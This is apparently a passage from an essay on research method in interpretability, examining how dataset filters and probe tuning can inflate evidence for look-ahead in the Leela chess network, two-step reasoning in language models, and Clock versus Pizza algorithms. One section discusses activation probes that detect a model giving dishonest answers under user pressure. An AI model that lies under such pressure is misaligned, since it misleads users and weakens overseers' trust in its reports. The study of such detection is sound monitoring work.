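The filter influenced which mechanism the researchers found. They looked for the head with the largest average effect on a dataset in which five out of six puzzles begin with the capture of the piece that has just moved. If the filter had used a weak network that was good at sacrifices and bad at quiet moves, the same procedure might have singled out a different head, or none. L12H12 does help Leela solve some puzzles, but it stands out partly because of which puzzles were chosen.

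Cruz also found that the head seems to respond to the 112 pattern wherever it occurs in a line, at moves 3 to 5 as well as at moves 1 to 3. This is better explained by a mechanism that Leela reuses for different future moves than by a separate memorised rule for each. However, Cruz lists several patterns that don't behave as expected, and concludes that the evidence can't settle whether Leela plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

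### Looking ahead or recognising a pattern?

A reader had raised the same difficulty in the comments under the post by Jenner and colleagues. Strong players often play a move like the knight to g6 at once because they know the pattern. The black king is in the corner and can't escape to the next square, and a white rook can reach the h-file. A network could learn this pattern from many examples and then learn the exceptions one at a time, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 or a black knight guards h4. Such a network would need information about h4 to choose the first move, so interfering with that information would harm its play and produce the patching result, even if the network never worked through the moves.

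Jenner replied that he saw a spectrum rather than two separate kinds of process. A network could learn the pattern for just these squares, for mirror images of them, for any piece that can't recapture, and so on up to a fully general procedure. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. He took the heads that work across many different positions as evidence of shared machinery for considering future moves. The reader thought the real difference would show in combinations new to the network, which look-ahead could solve but stored patterns could not.

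The reader then tried to test this with Leela's second output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. If Leela chooses a move because it has found a forced checkmate, it should also estimate a high chance of winning. The reader collected 193,704 composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games, then removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with a conventional chess engine. This left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the difficulty is to win as fast as possible, but Leela's training did not reward speed. The reader therefore kept only the problems with one winning move, which left 1,895, about 1% of the original collection.

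Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the puzzles. But when it found the first move of a forced checkmate, it estimated its chance of winning at only around 40%, compared with about 30% when it missed the move. The estimate didn't depend on how far away the checkmate was. Leela also solved long checkmates more often than short ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it were calculating. The reader concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but accepted that it might contribute occasionally.

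Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move without recognizing the tactic that makes it work. His team had used the weak network to avoid this. Finding the first move is some evidence that Leela recognized the tactic if the weak network misses that move, but little evidence otherwise. The reader had also considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected critics to object that this would select the puzzles that networks of this kind are bad at.

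The two studies disagree here partly because the same filter has a different effect in each. Jenner's team removed the puzzles that the weak network can solve, then those that Leela can't. This leaves the puzzles on which Leela's extra ability matters most, whatever that ability is. The reader's test keeps Leela's failures for comparison, so adding the weak-network filter there would mostly have made Leela look worse.

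The reader's test has weaknesses too. As the reader acknowledges, long problems may have more natural first moves than short ones. The test also assumes that Leela's choice of move and its estimate of winning reflect the same judgement, but the two can disagree. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports thousands of puzzles in which Leela chooses the wrong move. In 97.0% of them, it gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the one after its own. Since the estimate can favour a move that Leela doesn't play, a modest estimate doesn't prove that Leela played a move without calculating why it wins.

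The two datasets differ enough that both results could be right. Leela could represent the next few moves in familiar kinds of sacrifices and still mostly guess in artificial problems. Jenner himself found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

### Puzzles that Leela gets wrong

Leela solved every puzzle in the look-ahead dataset, and selecting on success can change the mix of methods in the data. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined what happens without this filter. They switched off Leela's later layers to find out which move it would choose if it stopped early. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten", an earlier layer would choose the correct move but the full network chooses a different one.

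They still required that the weak network fail and that the reply be forced. This gave them 8,648 forgotten puzzles, alongside 23,601 that Leela solves. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the correct earlier moves have been played.

All three lines of evidence reappeared. The square of the 3rd move was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. Removing the one weight in L12H12 reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. The effects of the interventions were somewhat smaller, which the researchers attributed to Leela giving the correct move a lower probability to begin with.

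This answers the objection that the L12H12 result was circular. Jenner and colleagues had picked the head from 360 because of its large effect, then studied it on the puzzles they had used to pick it. The forgotten puzzles act as a fresh sample, because Leela gets them wrong and so the original dataset can't have included them. The head passed the test on these puzzles too, so the evidence now seems unlikely to depend on Leela giving the right final answer.

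However, the new dataset still requires some layer to produce the correct move, even though the final output no longer has to be correct. With 15 layers, one might sometimes produce the right move by luck. Luck can't be the usual explanation, because in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles the correct move was still Leela's first choice just before the last step of the last layer. But the researchers did not test puzzles in which no layer finds the solution.

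They write that neither dataset filters for look-ahead, so any effects are "emergent rather than selected for". It's true that they did not choose puzzles by the size of the patching effect, but a filter can favour a mechanism indirectly. The weak-network filter is still in place, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. The new result therefore comes from the same kind of position that showed the strongest effects before, and it can't show what happens in other kinds.

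One of the paper's results does depend on selection by patching. Removing the single weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of a subset of the forgotten puzzles. The subset contains only puzzles in which patching had already shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. This selection is reasonable for measuring how much the weight matters when the mechanism is active, but the result doesn't mean that the weight decides the move in 29.9% of all forgotten puzzles.

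### Which claims survive

The evidence still supports the claim that Leela sometimes represents a future move and uses it to choose its current move. Filtering probably made the evidence look stronger and more regular, but it is a poor explanation for all of it. The main comparisons are between interventions on the same filtered puzzles, so a filter that merely selected puzzles in which Leela is easy to disturb would have raised the effects on other squares as well. To create the result by itself, the filter would have had to favour the square of the 3rd move in particular. The choice of altered boards might do that to some extent, but it would not explain why a single attention weight between the right two squares matters so much.

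How often the network looks ahead is much less certain. Removing the one weight in L12H12 has a large effect in more than 10% of the 22,500 filtered puzzles, or at least 0.25% of the original 900,000. The true share could be far higher, because other heads may have a similar role and nobody has published the same measurements for the discarded puzzles. But Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect even after filtering, and he wrote in a comment under his and his colleagues' post that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. Running the same tests on a few thousand discarded puzzles and a few thousand ordinary positions would give a much better estimate.

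A stronger claim would be that Leela searches, meaning it compares several possible lines of play. Jenner and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. Cruz does claim that Leela considers alternatives, based on puzzles in which it doesn't clearly favor either of two first moves. Interfering with the later square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing them. This first result is interesting, but the sample is tiny and unusual. The test's conditions reduced 4,062,423 puzzles to 609, or 0.015%, and the groups in the analysis contained between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

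The experiments don't yet establish that Leela looks ahead *instead of* recognising patterns. The filter can rule out only patterns that the weak network has learned, and Leela, with about 280 times as many weights, could have learned others. Whether the paper's title is justified depends on what "look-ahead" means. In the post, Jenner uses the word to mean representing future moves along the best line, and the evidence supports that. The reader meant going through the moves and judging the positions they lead to, which none of these experiments shows.

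The reader proposed an experiment that could show whether a network works through the moves or relies on stored patterns. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but would leave one tactical pattern out of the checkmate training. A network that works through the moves should still predict checkmates that use this pattern, because it can find the moves and recognise the final position, whereas one that relies on stored patterns should miss them. Jenner expected a network to pass this test easily for a narrow pattern, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as every checkmate on the back row. He also thought the result would depend on how much of the network the two tasks share, so even this experiment might not give a clear answer.

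## When does filtering remove misleading evidence?

Jenner and colleagues could filter out only the chess patterns that a weaker network had also learned, and nobody knows which other patterns Leela relies on. Researchers can test the rival explanation more directly with two-step factual questions, like the one about Dallas that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered partly by first identifying Texas. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", the same algorithm would first find the performer, John Lennon, and then use this intermediate answer, called the *bridge*, to retrieve his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers make the model answer without writing out any reasoning, so both steps have to happen in its activations.

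The rival explanation is that the model uses a shortcut, a direct link between the subject and the answer like the one from Dallas to Austin. Pages about *Imagine* often mention Yoko Ono, so a model could connect the two without going through John Lennon. A shortcut can even give the right answer for an irrelevant reason. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "the United States" because she is American. The answer is correct, but only because she was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that language models frequently take shortcuts.

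### Evidence from unfiltered questions

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three sizes of the language model Llama 2 on 45,595 questions of 52 types, such as "Who is the mother of this song's singer?" They chose well-known subjects, but they didn't remove questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, and they didn't require the model to answer correctly.

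They tested each step separately. For the first step, they checked whether a prompt about the singer of "Superstition" made the activations point more strongly to Stevie Wonder's name than a prompt about the singer of "Thriller" did. For the second, they altered the activations to strengthen that name slightly and checked whether the model's answer became more like its answer to a direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother. By chance, each test would succeed half the time, and both would succeed a quarter of the time.

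In the smallest model, at whichever layer gave the best result, the first test succeeded for 71% of prompts, the second for 64%, and both for 46%. In the largest model, the first test succeeded for 78% and the second for 61%, so larger models seemed to improve only at the first step.

The first test can succeed even if the model doesn't work out who sang the song, because it may associate "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder whatever the prompt asks about the song. Yang and colleagues also ran a control that keeps the song but changes the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". In the smallest model, the rate for both steps together then fell from 46% to 38%, as one would expect if association had contributed to the first result. The second test shows that the model can use the bridge when researchers strengthen it, but not that the model was already relying on it.

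The results varied widely by type of question. For 12 of the 52 types (23%), the largest model showed what Yang and colleagues call strong evidence of both steps. In their abstract, they describe the model as using the two-step pathway in more than 80% of such prompts, but their threshold for both steps together was 64% (0.8 × 0.8). The 12 is also the highest of six counts, one for each combination of model size and version of the first test. The other five ranged from 3 to 9.

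In one type that passed in every model, the answer is a national anthem and the bridge is a country. Models may be unusually good at combining facts about countries. But a country's capital, president and anthem tend to appear on the same page, so a direct link that skips the country is especially plausible. Without a filter for shortcuts, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Asking the question with a piece missing

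In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. They started with 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", and gave each of six models two shortened versions of every question. One left out the subject ("The spouse of the performer is") and the other left out one relation ("The spouse of *Imagine* is"). If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to either version, they dropped the question for that model. This is a better test for shortcuts than the weak chess network because it uses the model under study.

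The filter removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model, leaving between 70,334 and 74,056. It probably removed a larger share of the questions that the model answered correctly, because it removes a question only if the model can produce the right answer from a shortened prompt. For example, if a model answered 30% of the questions correctly from the full prompt, and those included every question that the filter removed, losing 14% of all questions would remove almost half of its right answers.

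The filter can wrongly discard some questions and wrongly keep others. A model might complete "The spouse of *Imagine* is" by guessing that the prompt means the performer, and then combine the two facts as the algorithm requires. The filter would discard this question although the model reasoned in two steps. It would miss a shortcut that needs the whole prompt, such as a memorised sentence about the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. Because it checks only the model's first choice, it would also miss a shortcut that makes "Yoko Ono" a close second.

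Biran and colleagues then looked for the bridge and the answer in the activations using Patchscopes, a technique that inserts activations into a separate prompt and has the model describe their content. In Llama 3 8B, when the model answered correctly, they could read the bridge at the end of the phrase describing it in 46% of cases, starting at layer 8.9 on average. They could read the final answer at the end of the prompt in 74% of cases, starting at layer 13.5 on average. The bridge became readable before the answer in all six models, as expected under the two-step algorithm.

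However, the bridge was also readable in 46% of the questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong. In another model, the bridge was slightly easier to find in failures than in successes. So a readable bridge is poor evidence that the model used it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier studies, in which later layers often failed to use a bridge that the model had correctly retrieved.

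### Requiring the model to know both facts

A model can get a two-step question wrong because it fails to combine two facts or because it never learned one of them. To study the first kind of failure, Biran and colleagues kept a wrong answer only if the model answered correctly when asked about each fact separately.

The filter for right answers was less strict and required only that the model recall the first fact. A model could therefore count as successful on the *Imagine* question even if it couldn't name John Lennon's spouse when asked directly. This would be odd if the model combined the two facts, but expected if it used a shortcut. Requiring both facts for right answers too would have provided a second check on the shortcut filter.

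To balance the kinds of bridge, the researchers sampled up to 100 successes and 50 failures for each kind. This left 172 to 656 successes and 202 to 595 failures per model. The sample for the smaller of the two Pythia models included 173 successes, from about 73,000 questions that had passed the shortcut filter. At most one kind of bridge can have reached the limit of 100 in that sample, so the researchers had used every success they could find for the others.

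Their best-known result concerns the failures. They suspected that a model sometimes finds the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. To test this, they took activations from a later layer and put them back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to retrieve the second fact. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the prompt. But they counted a failure as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, some of which might work by luck. The 66% also applies only to failures in which the model knew both facts, since extra layers can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

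In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by whether the model got the full question and each single fact right. Their counts show how much the requirement matters. The table gives the counts for two-step questions and percentages calculated from them.

| Two-step questions | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, both facts known | 233 | 609 |
| Wrong, both facts known | 298 | 420 |
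| Wrong, at least one fact unknown | 562 | 301 |
| Success rate over all three rows | 21% | 46% |
| Success rate when both facts are known | 44% | 59% |

Over all three rows, Llama looks more than twice as good as GPT-J. Among questions where the model knows both facts, it is only about a third better, so much of its advantage comes from knowing more. Both comparisons are valid, but the 46% is closer to a measure of how often the model reasons in two steps, and the 59% to a measure of whether it combines facts it knows. A paper that reports only the second figure can easily make two-step reasoning seem more common than it is.

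Even the 59% may overstate how often Llama combines facts, because some of its right answers may come from shortcuts. If 200 of the 609 right answers did, removing those questions would leave 409 correct out of 829, or 49%.

The three groups also leave out questions that a model answers correctly despite getting one of the single facts wrong, and there may be many of these. The groups add up to 1,330 questions for Llama but only 1,093 for GPT-J. If Liu and colleagues gave both models the same questions, GPT-J must have answered at least 237 correctly despite getting at least one single fact wrong, slightly more than the 233 it answered correctly while getting both facts right. Awkward wording in a single-fact question could explain some of these, but a large group would suggest that shortcuts are common.

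Liu and colleagues also found that the steps don't always appear in order. In four-step questions, they could read Llama's final answer from around layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6, whether or not they filtered out noisy readings. They found no such reversal in two-step questions, so their result doesn't contradict the order that Biran and colleagues reported. Liu and colleagues compare the early answer to an intuition, but a direct link from the question to the answer would produce much the same readings, and sorting questions by known facts doesn't rule out such a link.

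### Questions without shortcuts

Filtering for known facts tends to conflict with filtering out shortcuts. A model is most likely to know facts about famous people and places, but these also have the most direct links in its training text. A strict shortcut filter would leave mostly obscure subjects, and the model often wouldn't know the facts about them. Few questions would pass both filters, and those might not be typical of the questions people ask. Keeping questions with shortcuts would give a larger and more typical sample but exaggerate the evidence for two-step reasoning.

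Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts, so that no earlier text could have linked the subject to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which existing models, including GPT-4o, were trained on invented facts and then asked two-step questions about them. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. The first result alone would have suggested that the models can't do two-step reasoning at all. The second shows that they can in some cases, and that invented facts are also an unusual sample.

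Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models from scratch on artificial text. A standard model answered almost no two-step questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-step training example. They also designed models that pass the bridge back through the network a second time. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, their design got better at the questions and then worse, although it could still recall both facts. A filter for known facts would correctly keep these failures, because the model knows the facts but doesn't combine them.

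Another option is to put the facts in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to know them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test whose prompts contain three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Models with 8 billion weights got at most about 50% right, when guessing would give 33%. *REALHOP* (2026) also supplies evidence, but removes it for one step at a time to find questions that a model can still answer, and builds new questions that need every step. Both approaches avoid the problem of unknown facts, but finding facts in a prompt is a different task from recalling them from training.

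Newer models do much better on real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results on a new set of questions that combine facts language models already know. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon, and a direct link between Tesla and radon is hard to imagine. Without writing out its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly. Newer models aren't always better at this, as Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5. Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model gets its answers, but on questions like the Tesla one, it is far more plausible that the model combines facts than that it uses a shortcut. The poor results of older models are therefore no longer a good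 guide to what language models can do.

### Filtering a probe's data by what the model knows

Researchers use the same kind of filter when they train probes to detect a property such as dishonesty. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked whether a probe can work with only a few examples of the behaviour it should detect. They tested probes for dishonest answers and spam emails, and kept only examples where the model seemed to know the truth.

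By definition, a model that gives a false date for the Eiffel Tower under pressure from a user is being dishonest only if it would otherwise have given the right one. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore filtered their questions, keeping those the model had answered correctly before the pressure began.

The filter has a different effect for spam, because whether an email is spam doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The model was asked whether each email was spam, and the filter kept a spam email in the test data only if "Yes" scored higher than "No", and an ordinary email only if "No" scored higher. This removed every email the model misclassified, so the model's answers separate the remaining two groups perfectly. The filter is reasonable for testing whether a probe can read what the model believes. However, the probe's score would be misleading as a measure of its accuracy on unfiltered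 email, which includes spam that the model fails to recognise.

Tyagi and Heimersheim call their threshold "permissive" because it keeps emails on which the model is almost undecided. They suggest requiring a larger gap between the two scores. That would give a cleaner sample of the model's beliefs, but it would also leave only the most obvious emails, so the probe could score higher without being any better. They also suggest using a probe to decide what the model believes. This might be more accurate than asking the model, but selecting data with one probe and then testing a similar probe on it risks circularity.

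Their main finding is less vulnerable to these problems, because it compares two ways of training a probe on data that passed the same filter. When the training data had one to ten examples of spam or dishonesty, adding many examples of normal behaviour raised the average score of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the gain shrank to 0.012, and the probes caught slightly less spam at a fixed, low rate of false alarms.

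## How can tuning each setting separately create evidence of an algorithm?

Tyagi and Heimersheim averaged their results over the five best kinds of probe, which meant selecting probes rather than data. Almost every probing study involves similar choices, because researchers have to decide each probe's size, learning rate and training time. Trying several options and keeping the best is usually sensible, since a badly tuned probe can miss information that is there. But when researchers tune separately for each layer, task or network, they can create false differences between them or hide real ones.

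### The best of 20 tries

Suppose a probe can read some property from a trained network and an untrained one with the same 70% accuracy, whatever the probe's configuration. Because the test data are limited, each measured accuracy varies by chance around 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher tries 20 configurations on the trained network and reports the best result. She tries one configuration on the untrained network, which is only a control.

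If the chance errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of n tries is on average E(n) standard deviations above the mean, where

E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The formula weights each possible score x by the chance that one of the n tries scores x and all the others score lower.

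| Tries | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0% |

She can therefore expect to report 73.7% for the trained network and 70% for the control, although the two are equally easy to read. If she repeats the comparison at 15 layers, the average gap will still be 3.7 points, but its standard error will be only about 0.6, so the gap will look very reliable.

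In practice, the inflation is often smaller, because she would normally test all 20 configurations on the same examples, and an easy set raises all their scores. If the configurations' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected advantage halves, to 0.93 standard deviations.

As with circular selection, she can remove this bias by choosing the configuration on one part of the data and reporting its accuracy on another. Its expected accuracy there is 70%.

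If some configurations really are better than others, the comparison can be unfair even on new data. Suppose luck plays no part and the configurations' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 then scores about 73.7% on any data, while a control with one randomly chosen configuration still averages 70%. This gap comes entirely from unequal effort, so the control needs 20 tries too. Without new data, a gap can remain even when the effort is equal. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 points on the trained network but only 1 point on the control, taking the best of 20 for both leaves a gap of 1.9 points.

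### Swapping in an older probe recipe

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) tested how much a probe's settings matter in practice. They used a language model with 350 million weights, trained on short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. The training text shows the grid before and after each program, but not in between. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces a rock at the intermediate steps. They then trained the same kind of probe on false labels, which they made by changing what the actions mean, for example so that "turn right" turns the robot left. Their main score is the accuracy on the true labels minus the accuracy on the false ones. Both probes use the same settings, so neither gets more tuning.

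Jin and Rinard calculated this score in four ways, depending on whether they trained the probe, and whether they tested it, on steps that could have been the end of a training program. To check the probe's settings, they repeated everything with the probe design and training recipe from their 2023 study. That recipe had no dropout (randomly switching off parts of the probe during training), four times the batch size, five times as many training steps and a fifth as much data. The general trends held and all four scores stayed above zero, but two were slightly lower. They suspect the larger batches and the lack of dropout caused the drop, but they changed everything at once and so can't say which change was responsible. The result is reassuring, though the test is mild because it used only one alternative recipe, from the same team.

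Subtracting the accuracy on false labels made more difference. With the largest probe, accuracy on the true labels was about 58% for one of the four measurements and 51% for another. After the subtraction, the order reversed, with about 7 points for the first and 15 for the second. The choice of false labels mattered even more. When the false labels only swapped left and right turns, the difference between accuracy on the true and false labels fell to about zero. The paper attributes this to the two sets of labels being too similar, since swapping the turns usually just mirrors the robot's path.

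Jin and Rinard argue that if any probe settings give a positive difference, the language model has contributed something, even if other settings fail to show it. This is correct for true accuracies, but researchers have only estimates. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Joshi and colleagues warn that unless researchers commit to a precise quantity, even well-designed metrics may give good scores to structure that is hardly different from a random baseline. The risk of a false positive is small in Jin and Rinard's experiment, because all three probes gave positive scores on all four measurements.

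### Uneven profiles across layers

Researchers often plot a probe's accuracy layer by layer and interpret a rise as a sign that the network is gradually computing its answer. Tuning can also produce that rise. A researcher who expects the answer to appear late may tune the probe more at later layers. If she tries 1, 5, 20 and 100 configurations at four successive layers, her reported accuracies will climb from 70% to 75%, as in the table above, even if nothing changes between the layers.

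Tuning can also make a network seem to compute two quantities in a particular order. Suppose an intermediate result and a final answer are equally readable, with probe accuracy for both starting at 50% in layer 4 and rising 5 points per layer to 70% in layer 8. If better tuning adds 10 points to the probe for the intermediate result, that probe reaches 70% in layer 6, and the network seems to compute the intermediate result two layers before the final answer.

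Separate tuning can also hide a real rise in accuracy. Suppose a linear probe scores 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on four layers, while a large probe scores 90% on all of them because it can do the remaining computation itself. A researcher who picks the best probe for each layer gets 90% every time and may conclude that the network does nothing in these layers.

Neither curve is simply the right one. A layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer it was computed from, so a perfect probe with access to whole layers would never do better on a later one. A rise therefore means that the property has become easier for a certain kind of probe to read. This can be good evidence of computation, since putting an answer into a usable form is much of what computing it involves, but only if the kind of probe stays the same. (A probe that reads only one position in a text is different,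 because new information can arrive from other positions.)

Using the same settings everywhere isn't always fair either. Many probes include a penalty on large weights, to stop them from fitting noise. With a single activation x and a target y, such a probe chooses the weight w that minimises

Σ(y − wx)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty shrinks the best weight by a factor of S / (S + λ), where S is the sum of x² over the data. Suppose that x predicts y perfectly in two layers, but the activations in the second layer are ten times larger. With λ = 100 and S = 100 in the first layer, the factor is 0.5, and the probe explains 75% of the variance in y. In the second layer, S is 10,000, the factor is 0.99, and the probe explains 99.99%. The layers contain exactly the same information, and the rise comes from holding λ fixed.

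Rescaling each layer's activations to the same spread solves this problem. When layers differ in more complicated ways, separate tuning is fairer, because settings that suit one layer will work less well for others. The researcher should then use the same kind of probe and the same number of tries for every layer, and report accuracy on data not used for tuning. If a rise in accuracy appears with both fixed and separately tuned settings, the way the settings were chosen is unlikely to have caused it.

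### Refitting can hide a failed prediction

A reference algorithm may have a free parameter. If researchers refit that parameter in every setting, the algorithm can match the network everywhere, even if the value fitted in one setting doesn't predict the network's behavior in another. The disagreement between the algorithm and the network then shows up as changes in the parameter rather than as a poor match.

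For example, someone who believes that a pendulum's period is proportional to its length (T = kL) could time three pendulums and fit a separate k to each one.

| Length | Measured period | k fitted to this pendulum | Prediction using k from the first pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.01 s | 2.01 | 2.0 s |
| 2 m | 2.84 s | 1.42 | 4.0 s |
| 4 m | 4.01 s | 1.00 | 8.0 s |

Suppose a theory says that a pendulum's period equals its length times a constant, k. This is wrong, because the period is proportional to the square root of the length. Yet if we fit k separately for each pendulum, the theory matches every period perfectly. The error appears when we keep the k from one pendulum and use it for another four times as long, because the predicted period is then twice the true one. We can also see the error in the separately fitted values, since k halves when the length quadruples. A study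 that refits a parameter should therefore publish the fitted values as well as the fits.

Refitting a parameter is legitimate when the theory predicts that it varies. Each pendulum has its own length, but all pendulums in one place share the same gravity, so fitting gravity separately to each would be suspicious. Researchers who compare a network with gradient descent have to decide whether gradient descent's step size may change with the number of examples. A good test is to fit the parameter in some settings and predict the results in others. If the predictions fail, researchers can still claim that the algorithm describes each setting separately, but not that one fixed procedure explains them all.

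### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks also have free parameters, which researchers set before training, and these can affect which algorithm a network learns. In the best-known example, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours instead of 12.

Earlier work had found that networks solve this task with the Clock algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models. The Clock adds angles on a circle, which requires multiplication because cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. A transformer's attention can multiply because it weights one part of the input by numbers it computes from another.

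The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two being added. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 5 and of 2 and 4 both lie towards 3, while the midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza. This needs no multiplication of the inputs. The weakness is that opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet.

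For inputs *a* and *b*, the two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(w(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the Pizza's also shrinks as *a* and *b* get further apart on the circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% and a Clock network got 100%.

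They measured the difference with a statistic called distance irrelevance, which is near 1 if the score of the right answer doesn't depend on the distance between the inputs, and near 0 if it depends almost entirely on that distance. A network with ordinary attention had a value of 0.85, and one whose attention was fixed regardless of input had a value of 0.17. When they isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for the Clock.

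Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the attention and the width of the network. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn it. A team that trained only one kind of network could have reported either algorithm as the one that networks learn, depending on which kind it chose.

The main plots look neater because they show only networks that place numbers on clear circles. This filter kept 34.31% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues also publish the one-layer plot without the filter, which is noisier, and leave the excluded networks for future study. So the choice between Clock and Pizza describes about a third of their one-layer networks. The boundary between the two is also somewhat arbitrary. They describe distance irrelevance above 0.4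 as typical of the Clock, but use 0.6 as the boundary when they calculate where networks switch.

### One algorithm or two?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, each remainder leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. A network can't split addition modulo 59 exactly this way, because 59 is prime. Instead, each group of neurons favours a set of nearby candidates on its own circle, and the network combines the groups to find the answer.

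This account leaves open how the network computes each part, and McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could do it very differently. An algorithm this loosely specified might be made to fit almost any result, much as refitting a parameter can make a model fit. But theirs predicts that networks need only about as many circles as the logarithm of the clock's size, and this prediction could fail. They counted the circles in networks trained on many clock sizes, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well.

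Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in such networks. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the input to the neurons after the attention layer. In both, this input formed the filled disc of midpoints expected from the Pizza, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of its variation. They found similar patterns in hundreds of networks they trained.

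This is strong evidence that supposed Clock networks begin much as Pizza networks do, but it doesn't show that the two kinds are identical. The statistical distance between networks with ordinary and with fixed attention was 0.78 on a measure that Zhong and colleagues had designed to tell the two kinds apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this a "very strong difference", although it was smaller than for any other pair of designs. They also found some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks that respond directly to the sum, as the Clock would require, and they describe attention as a weak source of this effect. Some of the remaining difference may come from the training settings, because they tuned each design separately and gave the ordinary-attention networks three times the learning rate of the fixed-attention ones and 25 times the weight decay (a pressure that keeps weights small).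 I think the evidence fits a continuum better than two separate algorithms, with most networks nearer the Pizza end than the name "Clock" suggests.

The literature hasn't settled the question either. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that one task can have several solutions, but it also mentions the attempt to unify the two.

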